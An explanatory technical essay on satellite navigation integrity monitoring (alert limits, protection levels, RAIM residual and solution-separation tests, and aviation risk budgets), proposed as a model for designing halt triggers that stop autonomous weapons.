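# Satellite navigation integrity monitoring as a model for weapon halt triggers

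## What navigation integrity is and what a weapon halt trigger must do

Navigation integrity is how far a user can trust a positioning system, including its ability to warn the user in time when its output is no longer safe to use. Civil aviation defined integrity numerically so that it could rely on satellite navigation systems such as the Global Positioning System (GPS), in which a receiver calculates its position from the travel times of satellite radio signals. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack a target without further human action. It too acts on information it computes itself, often where nobody can check the result, and its designers need a rule for when it should stop.

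Suppose a receiver reports a position 200 m from its true one for one minute, without warning, and stays within 2 m for the rest of the month. Its accuracy for the month will still look excellent, because accuracy describes how large errors typically are, at a common probability such as 50% or 95%, and one minute is about 0.002% of a month. The circular error probable (CEP), a similar measure that weapon designers rely on, would not reveal such a rare fault either, because it is the radius around the aim point within which half of the rounds land.

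Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an article in the European Space Agency's online encyclopedia of satellite navigation, puts civil aviation's accuracy requirements at the 95% level and its integrity requirements between 99.999% and 99.9999999%. Accuracy describes the system as a whole, while integrity supports the continuous decision about whether to keep using it. *GNSS Integrity and Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM)*, a textbook chapter by Pullen and Joerger on global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), ties the need for integrity to applications in which an error past some limit could kill people.

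Concern about integrity dates from the first evaluations of GPS for civil aircraft. Weaver, Zampieri and Osechas (2023), in *Protection Level Formulations for Distance Measuring Equipment (DME)*, recall that the existing ground beacons had monitors that could shut off a faulty station within seconds. GPS alone had nothing comparable, so a satellite could keep sending a bad signal to every aircraft in view.

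### The terms, on one landing approach

LPV-200 is a satellite-guided approach that an aircraft may follow down to 200 feet, where the pilot must either see the runway or climb away. The textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM* sets out its requirements. (RAIM is the receiver's own check of its satellites against each other.) For accuracy, 95% of vertical errors must stay below 4 m. The other requirements deal with rarer and worse events.

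The alert limit is the largest error that an operation can tolerate. It is fixed in advance for each operation, regardless of how good the receiver is, and for LPV-200 it is 35 m vertically and 40 m horizontally. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows up to 556 m horizontally for the least demanding satellite-guided approaches, so the 200 m error above would be tolerable there but is five times the horizontal limit for LPV-200. Cambridge Wireless' *GNSS Integrity for Autonomous Driving*, an article by a director at the receiver maker u-blox, gives a limit of about 1 m for working out which lane a car is in.

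Time-to-alert is the longest permitted delay between the onset of a dangerous error and the warning. For LPV-200 it is 6 seconds. An airliner on approach at 70 m/s covers 420 m in that time, and a missile at 250 m/s covers 1.5 km, so a weapon designer could not simply copy the figure.

A dangerous error presented as trustworthy is hazardously misleading information. The probability of that event is the integrity risk, and LPV-200 caps it at two in ten million approaches:

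P(error > alert limit, and no warning within the time-to-alert) ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach

Sources define integrity risk differently. Navipedia defines it as the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit at any moment, and covers the delay in warning separately, under the term "integrity failure". The definition that includes the delay suits weapons better, because a warning that arrives after impact is useless. Weaver and colleagues write the requirement as three numbers: permitted risk, alert limit and time-to-alert. Without all three, the requirement is too indefinite to test a system against.

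The protection level is a bound on the current error. The receiver continually recomputes this bound, and the true error may exceed it only with that very small probability. The Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) is a network of ground stations that monitors GPS and broadcasts corrections and error estimates to aircraft by satellite. From October to December 2025, the vertical protection level at Kansas City was within about 20 m for 99% of the time, according to the FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026).

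Continuity and availability measure how much service is left once the integrity requirement has been met. The RNT Foundation's *PNT Terms Definitions* (2025), a glossary of positioning and timing terms, defines continuity as the probability that a service available at the start of an operation lasts until its end. For LPV-200, the probability of losing continuity from all causes combined may be at most 8 × 10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds. Availability is the share of time in which the protection level is below the alert limit, so that an aircraft may begin the approach. LPV-200 availability over the same three months was 100% at Atlanta and 98.93% at Barrow, in northern Alaska.

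### Why the receiver compares a bound with the limit

A receiver in flight uses the geometry of the satellites in view and a statistical model of how far each signal may be off to compute a protection level, which is a distance that the position error should almost never exceed. If the protection level is smaller than the alert limit, the operation may go ahead. The receiver cannot compare the error itself with the alert limit, because computing the error requires the true position. *Advanced RAIM* notes the practical advantage that a receiver that outputs a protection level does not need to store the alert limit, which changes from one operation to the next.

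The FAA's figures suggest how cautious the bound is. WAAS sets the vertical protection level at 5.33 times the standard deviation of the modelled error. In a bell-shaped distribution, about one error in ten million lies beyond 5.33 standard deviations, and 5% lie beyond 1.96. If the model described real errors exactly, the error would exceed 37% of the protection level (1.96 divided by 5.33) one second in twenty. At most sites the FAA took nearly eight million samples over the quarter, and the largest ratio of vertical error to protection level it found at any of them was 32%, at Chicago.

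Engineers deliberately build in this pessimism by replacing the real error distribution with an overbound, a simple distribution that is at least as bad as the real one, especially for rare large errors. Aviation also applies what a GPS World article calls specific risk, which means the safety requirements must hold in the worst knowable or foreseeable combination of circumstances, not just on average. According to the article, the result is very conservative for users outside aviation.

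Integrity monitoring sometimes withdraws service when the position is accurate. When a solar storm disturbs the upper atmosphere, WAAS raises its error estimates, protection levels grow, and approaches become unavailable. On 2 October 2025, a storm reduced LPV-200 coverage over Canada for almost four hours.

### The Stanford diagram

Engineers check a protection level afterwards, at places where they know the true position. Once a second, the FAA compares each receiver's computed position with the surveyed position of its antenna. The Stanford diagram, a chart devised at Stanford University, plots each second as a point, with the true error on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical axis. The two are equal along the diagonal, so the bound held at any point above it. A vertical line and a horizontal line mark the alert limit on each axis.

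Take the 35 m vertical limit of LPV-200 and follow a single point.

The example starts with a true error of 1 m and a protection level of 20 m, which are ordinary values for the central United States. This is normal use because the protection level is greater than the true error and less than the alert limit, which puts the point above the diagonal and below the horizontal line.

At Iqaluit, in the Canadian Arctic, the largest vertical error of the quarter for approaches with a 50 m limit came during a solar storm on 3 December 2025. The error was 11.1 m, which the FAA gives as 24.8% of the protection level, so the protection level was about 45 m. That exceeded the 35 m limit for LPV-200, making it unavailable, but an approach with the 50 m limit could have continued. The true error was well inside both limits, but nothing aboard an aircraft could have established that.

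The next two positions are invented, because the FAA's quarter contains nothing like them. Let the protection level go back to 20 m while the true error grows to 25 m. The point slips below the diagonal. This is misleading information: the bound has failed, although the aircraft is still within the 35 m that the approach can tolerate. Let the error grow to 60 m while the protection level stays at 20 m, and the point crosses the vertical line into hazardously misleading information. The receiver that was 200 m off with full confidence belongs in the same region of a horizontal diagram. (A point can also lie below the diagonal but above the horizontal line. It does no harm, since the system has already declared itself unavailable.)

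An aircraft has only the height of the point, the protection level, to go by. If the error grows and the protection level does not, the point moves to the right and the cockpit display stays the same. *Advanced RAIM* describes one cause, a fault common to many satellites of one system, whose false signals agree so well that comparing them does not expose the error. It reports two cases in GLONASS, the Russian system. Deliberate deception is another cause. Walter, Wang and Blanch (2026), in *Limiting the Potential Impact of SBAS Spoofing*, write that the designers of augmentation systems such as WAAS did not regard counterfeit signals as a significant threat at the time, and that aviation receivers therefore "trust these signals absolutely".

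A clean integrity diagram is weaker evidence than it looks. *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram* (Tossaint, Samson and colleagues, 2006) shows that the usual plot includes every satellite in view, so good signals can hide a bad one, whereas a real user may be tracking only some of them. The paper recomputes the error and the protection level for every combination of four or more satellites, about 17 million combinations for one site in one day. With signals from a European test system received in the Canary Islands, a day that looked faultless on the ordinary diagram contained a huge number of combinations in which the error exceeded the protection level. The operational European system passed the same test at all six sites examined. The same doubt applies to a weapon with a spotless record from a test range, where reception is good.

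Trials alone cannot establish a risk this small either. Cambridge Wireless estimates that proving a risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour would take around a billion hours of driving. The estimate comes from an author whose company is developing a method that needs less testing, and it is on the high side, since 30 million hours without a failure would give 95% confidence that the risk is that low. That is still about 3,400 years of continuous operation. The numbers in an integrity requirement therefore rest on models of how failures happen, which testing can only check.

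### What a halt trigger has to decide

A halt trigger is a condition that makes an autonomous weapon stop, divert, disarm or ask a person before continuing. By analogy with navigation integrity, it needs a quantity the weapon can compute in flight, a limit people set before launch, a permitted probability of missing a dangerous error, and a deadline. People must set the deadline by working back from the last point at which the weapon can still turn away or disarm.

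It is harder to decide how a weapon should respond to an alert than how an aircraft should. A pilot who loses guidance climbs away and tries again or lands elsewhere, as crews rehearse. A weapon that breaks off its attack still has to come down somewhere, possibly with its warhead live, and a bad choice of place could do more harm than continuing.

False halts, meaning stops when nothing was wrong, probably do less harm. *Advanced RAIM* shows that a stricter threshold catches smaller faults but also trips more often on ordinary noise, and aviation can tolerate few interruptions close to the ground. A false halt usually loses a commander only the missile. Weapon thresholds could therefore be much stricter, except where the missile is defending a ship under attack.

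A trigger may have to answer any of four questions:

- Is the weapon where its navigation system places it? The error is a distance, there is a true answer, and engineers have long experience of what goes wrong. It is the question that an aircraft on approach faces.

- Are the target coordinates right? They come from outside the weapon, from a map, a drone or a soldier's report. A receiver with a 5 m protection level will guide a weapon just as precisely to the wrong address. The error is still a distance, so a bound on it is at least conceivable, but someone would have to know how often the people and systems that supply coordinates make gross mistakes. One wrong digit in the third decimal place of a latitude moves the aim point by 111 m or more.

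- Is the object what the system declares it to be? An identity error occurs when the system declares an object to be a permitted target and it is not. No number of metres separates a bus from a missile launcher, so an alert limit has no obvious meaning here, though a cap on the probability of error still does.

- Is the attack still permitted? Civilians may have walked into the area, the enemy may have surrendered, or a commander may have called the attack off. These facts can change after launch, and some of them leave no trace that a sensor could pick up. US military policy already contains a duty to terminate an engagement in some circumstances.

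Engineers built satellite navigation integrity to answer only the question of position. Inside GNSS's *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes* notes that the concept began with aeronautical users, whose standard defines it at the level of position. A position test therefore checks only one of the conditions a weapon must meet before attacking. Cases from aviation, rocketry, guided munitions and machine vision test how far the method applies to the remaining three questions.

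## How a receiver checks its satellites against each other

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) lets a satellite navigation receiver detect a faulty satellite without help from the ground. The receiver measures a pseudorange to each satellite, which is a distance calculated from the signal's travel time. Error in the receiver's clock makes every pseudorange too long or too short by the same amount. The receiver therefore needs four satellites to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the clock error. Almost any four pseudoranges will fit some position, even if one of them is badly wrong. Checking whether a fifth fits the same position can reveal the error. Inside GNSS's *GPS EASY Suite II* describes this consistency check as the fundamental principle of RAIM.

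Engineers worked out the method in the late 1980s, before GPS was complete. In 1986 Young Lee of the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, analysed two ways of checking satellites, by comparing ranges and by comparing positions. In his range comparison, as described in the textbook *Global Positioning Systems, Inertial Navigation, and Integration*, the receiver solves for its position with four satellites, uses that position to predict its distance to the others, and compares the predictions with the measurements. Brown and McBurney proposed a version in 1987 that also used past measurements. In 1988 Parkinson and Axelrad published a test based on residuals, the differences between the measured distances and those calculated from the best-fitting position. Sturza's parity method, from the same year, gives the same information in a more compact form.

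*GPS Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring*, an early report for the US transport department, concluded that the check, known as RAIM, works when the satellites are well spread across the sky, but that poor spread leaves predictable gaps of a few minutes. According to the *Milestone 2 Report* (2015) from EU-U.S. Cooperation on Satellite Navigation, RAIM has supported air navigation since 1993, but only for lateral guidance.

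### Five instruments and one position

The method is easiest to follow with one unknown. Suppose five instruments each measure how far a vehicle has travelled along a straight road. The true distance is 1,000 m, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 m. The instruments read 1,004, 993, 1,008, 996 and 999 m.

The least-squares estimate is the position that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between it and the readings. When the instruments are equally good, it is the average, here 1,000 m. The gaps, called residuals, are 4, −7, 8, −4 and −1 m. The square root of the sum of their squares, about 12 m, is a single measure of disagreement.

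Whether 12 m is a lot depends on how much disagreement ordinary noise produces. If the noise follows a bell curve, the sum of the squared residuals divided by the squared standard deviation follows a chi-squared distribution. Its shape depends on the number of spare measurements, which is four because the average uses up one of the five. The designer chooses how often the test may raise a false alarm and calculates the threshold from the distribution. At one false alarm per thousand checks, the threshold is 43 m, so the readings pass easily.

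With a 100 m fault, the third instrument reads 1,108 m. The average rises to 1,020 m and the residuals become −16, −27, 88, −24 and −21 m. Their combined size is 99 m, far over the threshold, so the test raises the alarm.

The example shows how one fault affects two quantities. A fault of size b in one of n instruments shifts the average by b/n, which is the harm it does. It also adds a residual of size b√((n−1)/n), which is the evidence it leaves. The ratio of harm to evidence is the slope:

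slope = (b/n) ÷ (b√((n−1)/n)) = 1/√(n(n−1))

The size of the fault cancels out, so the slope depends only on the number of instruments. For five instruments it is 0.22, so a fault that adds 1 m to the residual moves the answer by 22 cm. For two instruments it is 0.71. A low slope is good because any fault that moves the answer far also leaves a large residual.

The slope converts the threshold into a bound on position error. A fault that contributes just over 43 m of residual will often escape detection, because noise can bring the total back under the threshold. The designer therefore also chooses a missed-detection rate. For a rate of one in a thousand, the fault has to contribute 71 m of residual, a figure that comes from the non-central chi-squared distribution, which describes the residuals when a fault is present. Multiplying 71 m by the slope gives a position error of 16 m, the largest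 that a fault can cause while still having a one-in-a-thousand chance of going undetected.

Noise also moves the answer when nothing has failed. The average of five instruments has a standard deviation of 10/√5, or 4.5 m. The WAAS multiple of 5.33, for one error in ten million, turns that into an allowance of 24 m. Adding the two gives the protection level:

protection level = slope × hidden residual + 5.33 × σ/√n = 16 m + 24 m = 40 m

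Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) add the same two terms in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, which adapts RAIM to camera images, and call the sum conservative. The classic formula has only the slope term and can be too optimistic. In this example it would give 16 m, which ordinary noise alone would exceed about four times in ten thousand checks.

The next table repeats the calculation for fewer instruments, with the same noise, false-alarm rate and missed-detection rate.

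| Instruments | Slope | Alarm threshold | Error from a hidden fault | Allowance for noise | Protection level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 33 m | 45 m | 38 m | 83 m |
| 3 | 0.41 | 37 m | 27 m | 31 m | 58 m |
| 5 | 0.22 | 43 m | 16 m | 24 m | 40 m |

With an alert limit of 50 m, only the set of five could be used. The two-instrument set would be unavailable even if both instruments were working perfectly, because a fault in either could push the error past 50 m before the test detected it.

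One false alarm per thousand checks is too many for most purposes. If the receiver made one independent check each second, it would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes, and a weapon on a one-minute flight would have about a 6% chance of a false halt. *Advanced RAIM* cites a far stricter allowance of four in a million per 15 seconds for the airborne algorithm on a landing approach. With five instruments, applying four in a million to each check in the example raises the threshold from 43 m to 55 m but adds only about 3 m to the protection level. With two instruments, it adds about 9 m to the protection level. Extra instruments therefore also make it possible to reduce false halts with a smaller increase in the protection level.

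The alarm in the example would have sounded when the position was only 20 m wrong, half the protection level. Inside GNSS classes this as a false alarm because the error had not exceeded the bound, even though an instrument had failed. A weapon designer counting false halts would have to decide whether to include such stops.

### The same test with satellites

A receiver follows the same steps with four unknowns instead of one. It starts from a rough guess of its position, so that small changes in position produce proportional changes in each distance. The measurements then obey a linear equation:

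z = Hx + v + f

Here z lists the n pseudoranges as differences from the values expected at the guessed position, each divided by its own standard deviation. The vector x holds the corrections to the four unknowns. Each row of the matrix H describes how one satellite's distance changes as the unknowns change, which depends on the satellite's direction in the sky. The vector v is noise and f is the fault, which is zero when all is well. The receiver then works through six calculations:

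1. Position: x̂ = Az, where A = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ
2. Residuals: r = z − Hx̂, with size ‖r‖
3. Threshold T: the value for which P(χ² > T²) equals the allowed false-alarm rate, where χ² has n − 4 degrees of freedom
4. Slope of satellite i: √(A₁ᵢ² + A₂ᵢ²) ÷ √(1 − (HA)ᵢᵢ), where rows 1 and 2 of A give the east and north coordinates
5. Hidden residual λ: the value for which a fault that adds λ to the residual leaves ‖r‖ below T with the allowed missed-detection probability
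6. Horizontal protection level: largest slope × λ + kσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the horizontal position and k sets the allowance for noise

The receiver raises an alarm if ‖r‖ exceeds the threshold T. The horizontal protection level is the radius of a circle around the true position that should contain the reported position, except with a probability no greater than the permitted risk.

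The five instruments all have the same slope, but satellites can have different slopes. A satellite alone in its part of the sky strongly affects the position, and the others provide little check on it, so its slope is high. If the remaining satellites could not fix the position without it, its slope is infinite and the receiver cannot provide a protection level. The formula uses the largest slope because any of the satellites might fail.

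Only the position, the residuals and the comparison of ‖r‖ with T require measurements. The protection level depends on the satellites' directions and the assumed noise, both of which are known in advance, so an airline can check before departure whether RAIM will be available on arrival. A weapon's planners could do the same before launch, but their prediction could fail if hills, buildings or jamming blocked signals from some of the satellites they had counted on.

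The protection level is also proportional to the assumed noise. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded civil GPS signals, and studies of RAIM typically assumed a ranging error of 33.3 m for every satellite. Later analyses used figures such as 12.5 m and 7.5 m, according to Lee and Van Dyke's *Analysis Performed in Support of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of RTCA SC-159*, a study for the US committee that writes standards for aviation GPS receivers. With the same satellites, these lower figures reduce the protection level by factors of 2.7 and 4.4. Errors now also vary more between satellites, since signals from low in the sky pass through more of the atmosphere, so the receiver gives those satellites less weight.

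### How many satellites, and for what operation

Detecting a fault takes at least five satellites, and excluding the faulty one takes at least six. The instrument example shows why exclusion needs one more. When two instruments disagree, one must be wrong, but the readings don't show which. With a third, the faulty instrument is the one that disagrees with the other two. Similarly, a receiver with six satellites can remove each one in turn and test the remaining five, and only the set without the faulty satellite should pass.

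A barometric altimeter can stand in for one satellite because it supplies another equation for the same unknowns. Lee and Van Dyke found that adding one cut the longest gaps in RAIM coverage to about a third of their length. With 24 working satellites and an altimeter, fault detection was available 99.998% of the time for non-precision approaches. Exclusion was much harder to provide. Even with every satellite working, some places could go without it for more than an hour and a half at a time.

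In a non-precision approach, the aircraft receives left-right guidance but none on its descent path. International standards for it set a horizontal alert limit of 556 m (0.3 nautical miles), a time-to-alert of 10 seconds and an integrity risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Lee and Van Dyke explain how RAIM meets the integrity risk requirement. They take the rate of undetected GPS satellite failures as 10⁻⁴ per hour and require the receiver to detect 99.9% of position errors larger than the protection level. The receiver therefore misses one in a thousand, which gives a risk of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

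These limits suit an aircraft that keeps well clear of high ground. A weapon aimed at a single building would need an alert limit smaller than 556 m and enough good measurements to keep its protection level below that limit. Its designers would also need an equivalent of the failure rate, which in aviation comes from years of watching the satellites.

RAIM guarantees detection without assuming anything about how a fault develops. A satellite's clock may jump, drift slowly or behave in a way nobody has seen before, and the bound still holds because the calculation uses the worst possible size of fault. Lee and Van Dyke compared RAIM with methods that also use past measurements. One of these runs a separate filter for each expected kind of fault. It was very effective against those faults but could not guarantee detection of any others. Lee and Van Dyke concluded that no autonomous method was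 better than conventional RAIM if the guarantee had to cover every pattern of fault. A weapon designer would face the same choice between detecting known faults faster and protecting against unknown ones.

### Leaving out one satellite at a time

The second comparison in Lee's 1986 analysis, between positions, developed into a method called solution separation. The receiver calculates its position from all the satellites, then recalculates it leaving out each suspect satellite in turn. If a satellite is faulty, the position calculated without it stays sound, while the full position drifts away. The receiver raises an alarm when the full position is too far from any of the others.

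In the instrument example with the 100 m fault, the average of all five readings is 1,020 m and the average without the third instrument is 998 m, a separation of 22 m. Ordinary noise gives this separation a standard deviation of 2.2 m, and dividing the allowance of one false alarm per thousand among the five comparisons puts the threshold at 8.3 m. The separations for the other four instruments are between 4 and 7 m. Only the third instrument's separation exceeds the threshold, so the test both detects the fault and identifies the faulty instrument.

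*Advanced RAIM* gives the formula for the vertical protection level, which has the same form in any single direction:

2Q(PL/σ₀) + Σₖ pₖ Q((PL − Tₖ)/σₖ) = permitted integrity risk

Q(u) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds u. σ₀ and σₖ are the standard deviations of the full position and of the position without satellite k, pₖ is the probability that satellite k has failed, and Tₖ is the alarm threshold for that comparison. The first term covers ordinary noise, and each later term covers one possible failure. If satellite k has failed without triggering an alarm, the full position lies within Tₖ of the position without satellite k, which the failure doesn't affect. The full position's error can therefore exceed PL only if the other position's error exceeds PL − Tₖ.

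Suppose the chance that one of the five instruments has failed is one in ten thousand, and the total allowed risk is 2 × 10⁻⁷, which matches the figures used earlier. Solution separation then gives a protection level of 24 m, compared with 40 m for the residual method. The residual method gives a higher level because it adds the worst hidden fault to a full allowance for noise, as if both always reached their limits together, while solution separation weighs each by its probability.

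The result therefore depends on the assumed failure rate, but raising the chance of failure a hundredfold, to one in a hundred, increases the protection level only from 24 m to about 29 m. The source of those probabilities matters more for landing, where a newer version called advanced RAIM uses several satellite systems.

Both methods use the same measurements and would usually agree on an obvious fault. The residual test produces one number for the whole set and needs little computing. Solution separation requires computing an extra position for every fault considered, but it works directly in metres of position error, the quantity the user cares about. *Advanced RAIM* notes that for a single fault and a least-squares position, solution separation has the smallest integrity risk of any test with the same false-alarm rate.

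After detecting a fault, a receiver may exclude the suspect satellite and continue. In *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, Joerger and Pervan treat this as a tradeoff, because exclusion lowers the risk of losing service but raises the integrity risk, partly because the receiver may remove the wrong satellite. There is good reason to accept the added integrity risk for an aircraft on approach, since breaking off has its own dangers. For many weapons, a false halt has less serious consequences, so stopping at the first alarm would often be the better choice.

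### When every measurement is wrong together

If one cause adds 100 m to all five instruments, perhaps because they share a wrongly surveyed reference point, they read 1,104, 1,093, 1,108, 1,096 and 1,099 m. The average is 1,100 m, so it has moved by the full 100 m instead of a fifth of it. The residuals are still 4, −7, 8, −4 and −1 m because they come only from noise. The disagreement is still 12 m, below the threshold of 43 m, and the protection level is still 40 m. The true error is 100 m, which exceeds both the protection level and the alert limit of 50 m, so this is hazardously misleading information.

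Adding instruments does not help if they all have the same bias. A hundred of them would agree just as well and would produce a smaller protection level. Solution separation also fails, because leaving out any one instrument gives almost the same wrong average. *Advanced RAIM* gives an example with two instruments, in which an identical fault in both leaves the test statistic with the same distribution as if there were no fault.

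When most of the instruments share a fault, the check can reject the good ones. If the bias affects only the first three instruments, the readings are 1,104, 1,093, 1,108, 996 and 999 m, and the alarm sounds. A routine that allows for one faulty instrument finds no set of four that agrees, and stops. A routine that allows for two finds three that agree closely, so it discards the two good ones and reports 1,102 m.

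A receiver cannot detect pseudorange errors from its residuals if the errors f are exactly those it would have measured when displaced by d, so that f = Hd. The calculated position moves by d, and the residuals do not change. Bruvik and colleagues point out that, without any restriction on which faults can occur, the protection level would be infinite, since the receiver could never rule out a fault of this form. RAIM obtains a finite bound by assuming a limited list of faults, and the version in use since 1993 assumes that only one satellite fails at a time. One faulty satellite cannot produce errors of this form unless the others are too few or too badly placed to reveal the fault.

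Assuming a single fault is reasonable for a broken clock on one satellite, but not for errors made on the ground and sent to a whole constellation. EU-U.S. Cooperation on Satellite Navigation describes a GLONASS failure in April 2014 that affected most of its satellites. A receiver that used only GLONASS and assumed a single fault would have had no valid bound on its position error. A transmitter that counterfeits the signals of every satellite at once can deliberately create the same condition.

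A measurement whose errors have a different cause gives some protection. An altimeter does not depend on satellite clocks, so its reading would conflict with a false set of signals that shifted the aircraft's position vertically, though it might not conflict with a purely horizontal shift. Comparing independent satellite systems also helps, and *Advanced RAIM* reports that aviation treats simultaneous faults in several of them as unlikely enough to ignore. Adding another receiver of the same kind would give no such protection.

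The method depends on three conditions. The receiver must have more measurements than unknowns, a model must link the measurements so that one answer implies what each of them should be, and the faults must not agree with each other. Satellite navigation can meet all three for a weapon's own position, unless a common cause such as deception makes the faults agree. Target coordinates are harder to check. If a drone operator reports the wrong building and the coordinates pass through a headquarters, a launcher and the missile, all four will hold the same numbers. Comparing these copies of one measurement would catch a typing error made along the way but not the operator's mistake. A second drone that located the target separately would add a new measurement, but two operators who both mistook the same building for the target would still agree.

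## How a landing approach divides its risk budget

A receiver that checks its satellites against each other will still miss some faults, so aviation standards limit how often a missed fault may mislead a pilot. On an approach down to 200 feet, a single limit covers every cause of misleading guidance. Engineers divide that limit among the causes and must show that each one stays within its share.

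### Where the limits come from

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for flight standards, sets the requirements for LPV-200. The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019), a joint European and American working group, lists four limits on position error. The last row of the table gives a fifth limit, on lost guidance.

| What the limit applies to | Limit | How often an approach may exceed it |
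|---|---|---|
| Vertical error in ordinary use | 4 m | 5% of the time |
| Vertical error with no fault present | 10 m | 1 in 10 million |
| Vertical error from an undetected fault | 15 m | 1 in 100,000 |
| Error with no warning within 6 seconds | 35 m vertical, 40 m horizontal | 2 in 10 million |
| Loss of guidance | any | 8 in a million per 15 seconds |

The 4 m and 10 m limits come from the instrument landing system, in which an aircraft follows radio beams from transmitters beside the runway. Shively (2009), in *Analysis of Specified and Hypothetical GPS IIIC Integrity for LPV 200 Operations*, describes them as equivalent to the vertical accuracy of a Category I system, which guides aircraft down to 200 feet. If errors follow a bell curve, the 4 m limit permits a standard deviation of up to 2.04 m (4 divided by 1.96) and the 10 m limit permits up to 1.88 m (10 divided by 5.33), so a receiver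 that meets the 10 m limit also meets the 4 m limit.

The 15 m limit comes from flight trials. If the vertical guidance is wrong, the aircraft can be too close to the runway when it descends to 200 feet, and the crew, now landing by eye, may attempt an unusually steep descent. According to Shively, crews in the trials consistently landed acceptably when the error was below 15 m.

The 35 m alert limit is harder to justify on its own because it depends on the monitoring system. Shively tested it on a planned generation of GPS satellites that would guarantee their own integrity. Each satellite broadcasts a user range accuracy, a figure for the typical size of its ranging error, which he assumed to be 0.7 m. The guarantee would limit how often errors exceeded 4.42 times that figure, or 3.1 m, but would not control smaller errors. With the satellite positions that a 35 m limit allows, a 3.1 m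 ranging error could cause a vertical error of 24 m, well over 15 m.

Shively calculated that the alert limit would have to shrink to 10.6 m under that guarantee, or to 19.2 m if a bell curve also bounded the smaller errors. WAAS can use 35 m because its designers showed that whenever its protection level is below 35 m, the system also meets the other vertical limits. A weapon designer who used a WAAS alert limit with a different monitor would not have that assurance.

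The integrity risk comes from a target level of safety, the accident rate regulators will accept for a type of operation. They use that rate to derive how likely each contributing failure may be, and the permitted probability falls as the consequences get worse. In *Advanced RAIM*, a major failure may cause passengers discomfort, while a hazardous one may cause them serious or fatal injuries. The FAA's *Phase II of the GNSS Evolutionary Architecture Study* (2010), the plan from which advanced RAIM grew, classifies a misleading position as major (10⁻⁵) if the approach has only left-right guidance and as hazardous (10⁻⁷) for LPV-200.

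ICAO limits integrity risk to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach of about 150 seconds, or one misleading approach in five million. The study splits this limit evenly between vertical and horizontal errors.

### Dividing two in ten million

A fault tree starts with the event to avoid and branches into the ways it could happen. Each branch receives a share of the permitted probability, and the shares must not add up to more than the total. The FAA study allots 10 in 100 million approaches to the vertical half. It reserves 1.3 of these for faults that affect several satellites at once, leaving 8.7 for ordinary errors and single-satellite faults. The table continues the division for an example with ten satellites in view and equal shares.

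| Branch | Share, per 100 million approaches |
|---|---|
| All causes | 20 |
| Horizontal errors | 10 |
| Vertical errors | 10 |
| of which: faults on several satellites at once | 1.3 |
| of which: ordinary errors, no fault | 0.8 |
| of which: a fault on one satellite (10 satellites, 0.79 each) | 7.9 |

Martini, Rippl and Meurer, in *Integrity Support Message Architecture Design for Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring*, give the rule for filling in a fault branch:

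risk = P(fault occurs) × P(monitor misses it) × P(resulting error is dangerous)

The study assumes that each satellite has a one in 100,000 chance of being faulty during an approach. With ten satellites, 10,000 in every 100 million approaches would involve a faulty satellite, far more than the 7.9 allowed. If every undetected fault is dangerous, the receiver's own check may miss at most 7.9 of those 10,000 faults, or about one in 1,270.

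The study does not rely on the receiver to detect simultaneous faults on several satellites. It subtracts their assumed probability from the risk budget, so the total risk stays within the limit even if the receiver misses every one.

The risk in that branch grows quickly with the number of satellites. Ten satellites form 45 pairs, and the chance that both members of some pair fail independently is 45 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.45 in 100 million. Thirty satellites form 435 pairs, and the chance rises to 4.4 in 100 million, nearly half the vertical budget. The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup therefore has the receiver calculate the probability of each combination of faults and monitor combinations, starting with single faults, until the unmonitored ones total less than 8 in 100 million. The receiver counts that remainder against its budget.

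Engineers can also move shares of the budget between branches. The working group's algorithm has a total budget of 10 in 100 million and allocates 9.8 in 100 million to vertical errors, because they are harder to bound. A weapon aimed at a building would probably need most of the budget for horizontal errors instead.

### Claiming a probability nobody can count

The WAAS record shows that direct counting can establish little about the actual risk. The vertical bound held at every site in the FAA's report for the last quarter of 2025, but most sites logged the equivalent of only about 53,000 approaches. When an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. Here that limit is about 6 in 100,000, nearly 300 times the permitted risk.

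Even if every quarter since WAAS entered service in July 2003 had been as clean, one site's record would only show that the risk is below about 6 in ten million. Other sites would add less evidence than the same number of independent sites would, because they use many of the same satellites and corrections.

Ordinary ranging errors pose a similar problem. Martini and colleagues estimate that a worldwide network of 30 stations would need at least three years to collect 100 million samples. Allowing for the similarity between successive samples raises the estimate to more than ten years. Even 100 million independent samples would contain only about ten errors beyond the one-in-ten-million point.

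Engineers instead build the figure from parts supported by different kinds of evidence. Satellite faults happen often enough to be counted. Engineers calculate the chance that a receiver misses a fault from the satellite geometry and the noise model, as in the residual test. Overbounding covers the rare large errors that occur without any fault. Software errors have no meaningful failure rate, so the FAA requires developers to follow a design process that is stricter when a failure would be more severe.

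The multiplication is valid only if the parts are independent and the list of causes is complete, and one quarter's data cannot confirm either condition.

### Known faults and their rates

The list of satellite faults comes from decades of operation and from engineers' analysis of possible failures. The FAA study attributes most GPS faults to runaway satellite clocks and faulty data uploads from the ground. It also lists leaks that push a satellite off its orbit, distorted signals, gamma rays that corrupt a satellite's memory, and staff who fail to mark a satellite unhealthy before moving it.

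GPS had averaged about three major faults a year when the study appeared in 2010. Thirty satellites together operate for about 263,000 hours a year, so the rate is about one fault per 100,000 satellite-hours. The US government commits to the same limit in its published performance standard.

The count includes only errors larger than 30 m or 4.42 times the broadcast user range accuracy, whichever is smaller. This is a weakness for landing because errors of 2 to 7 m already matter for a precision approach.

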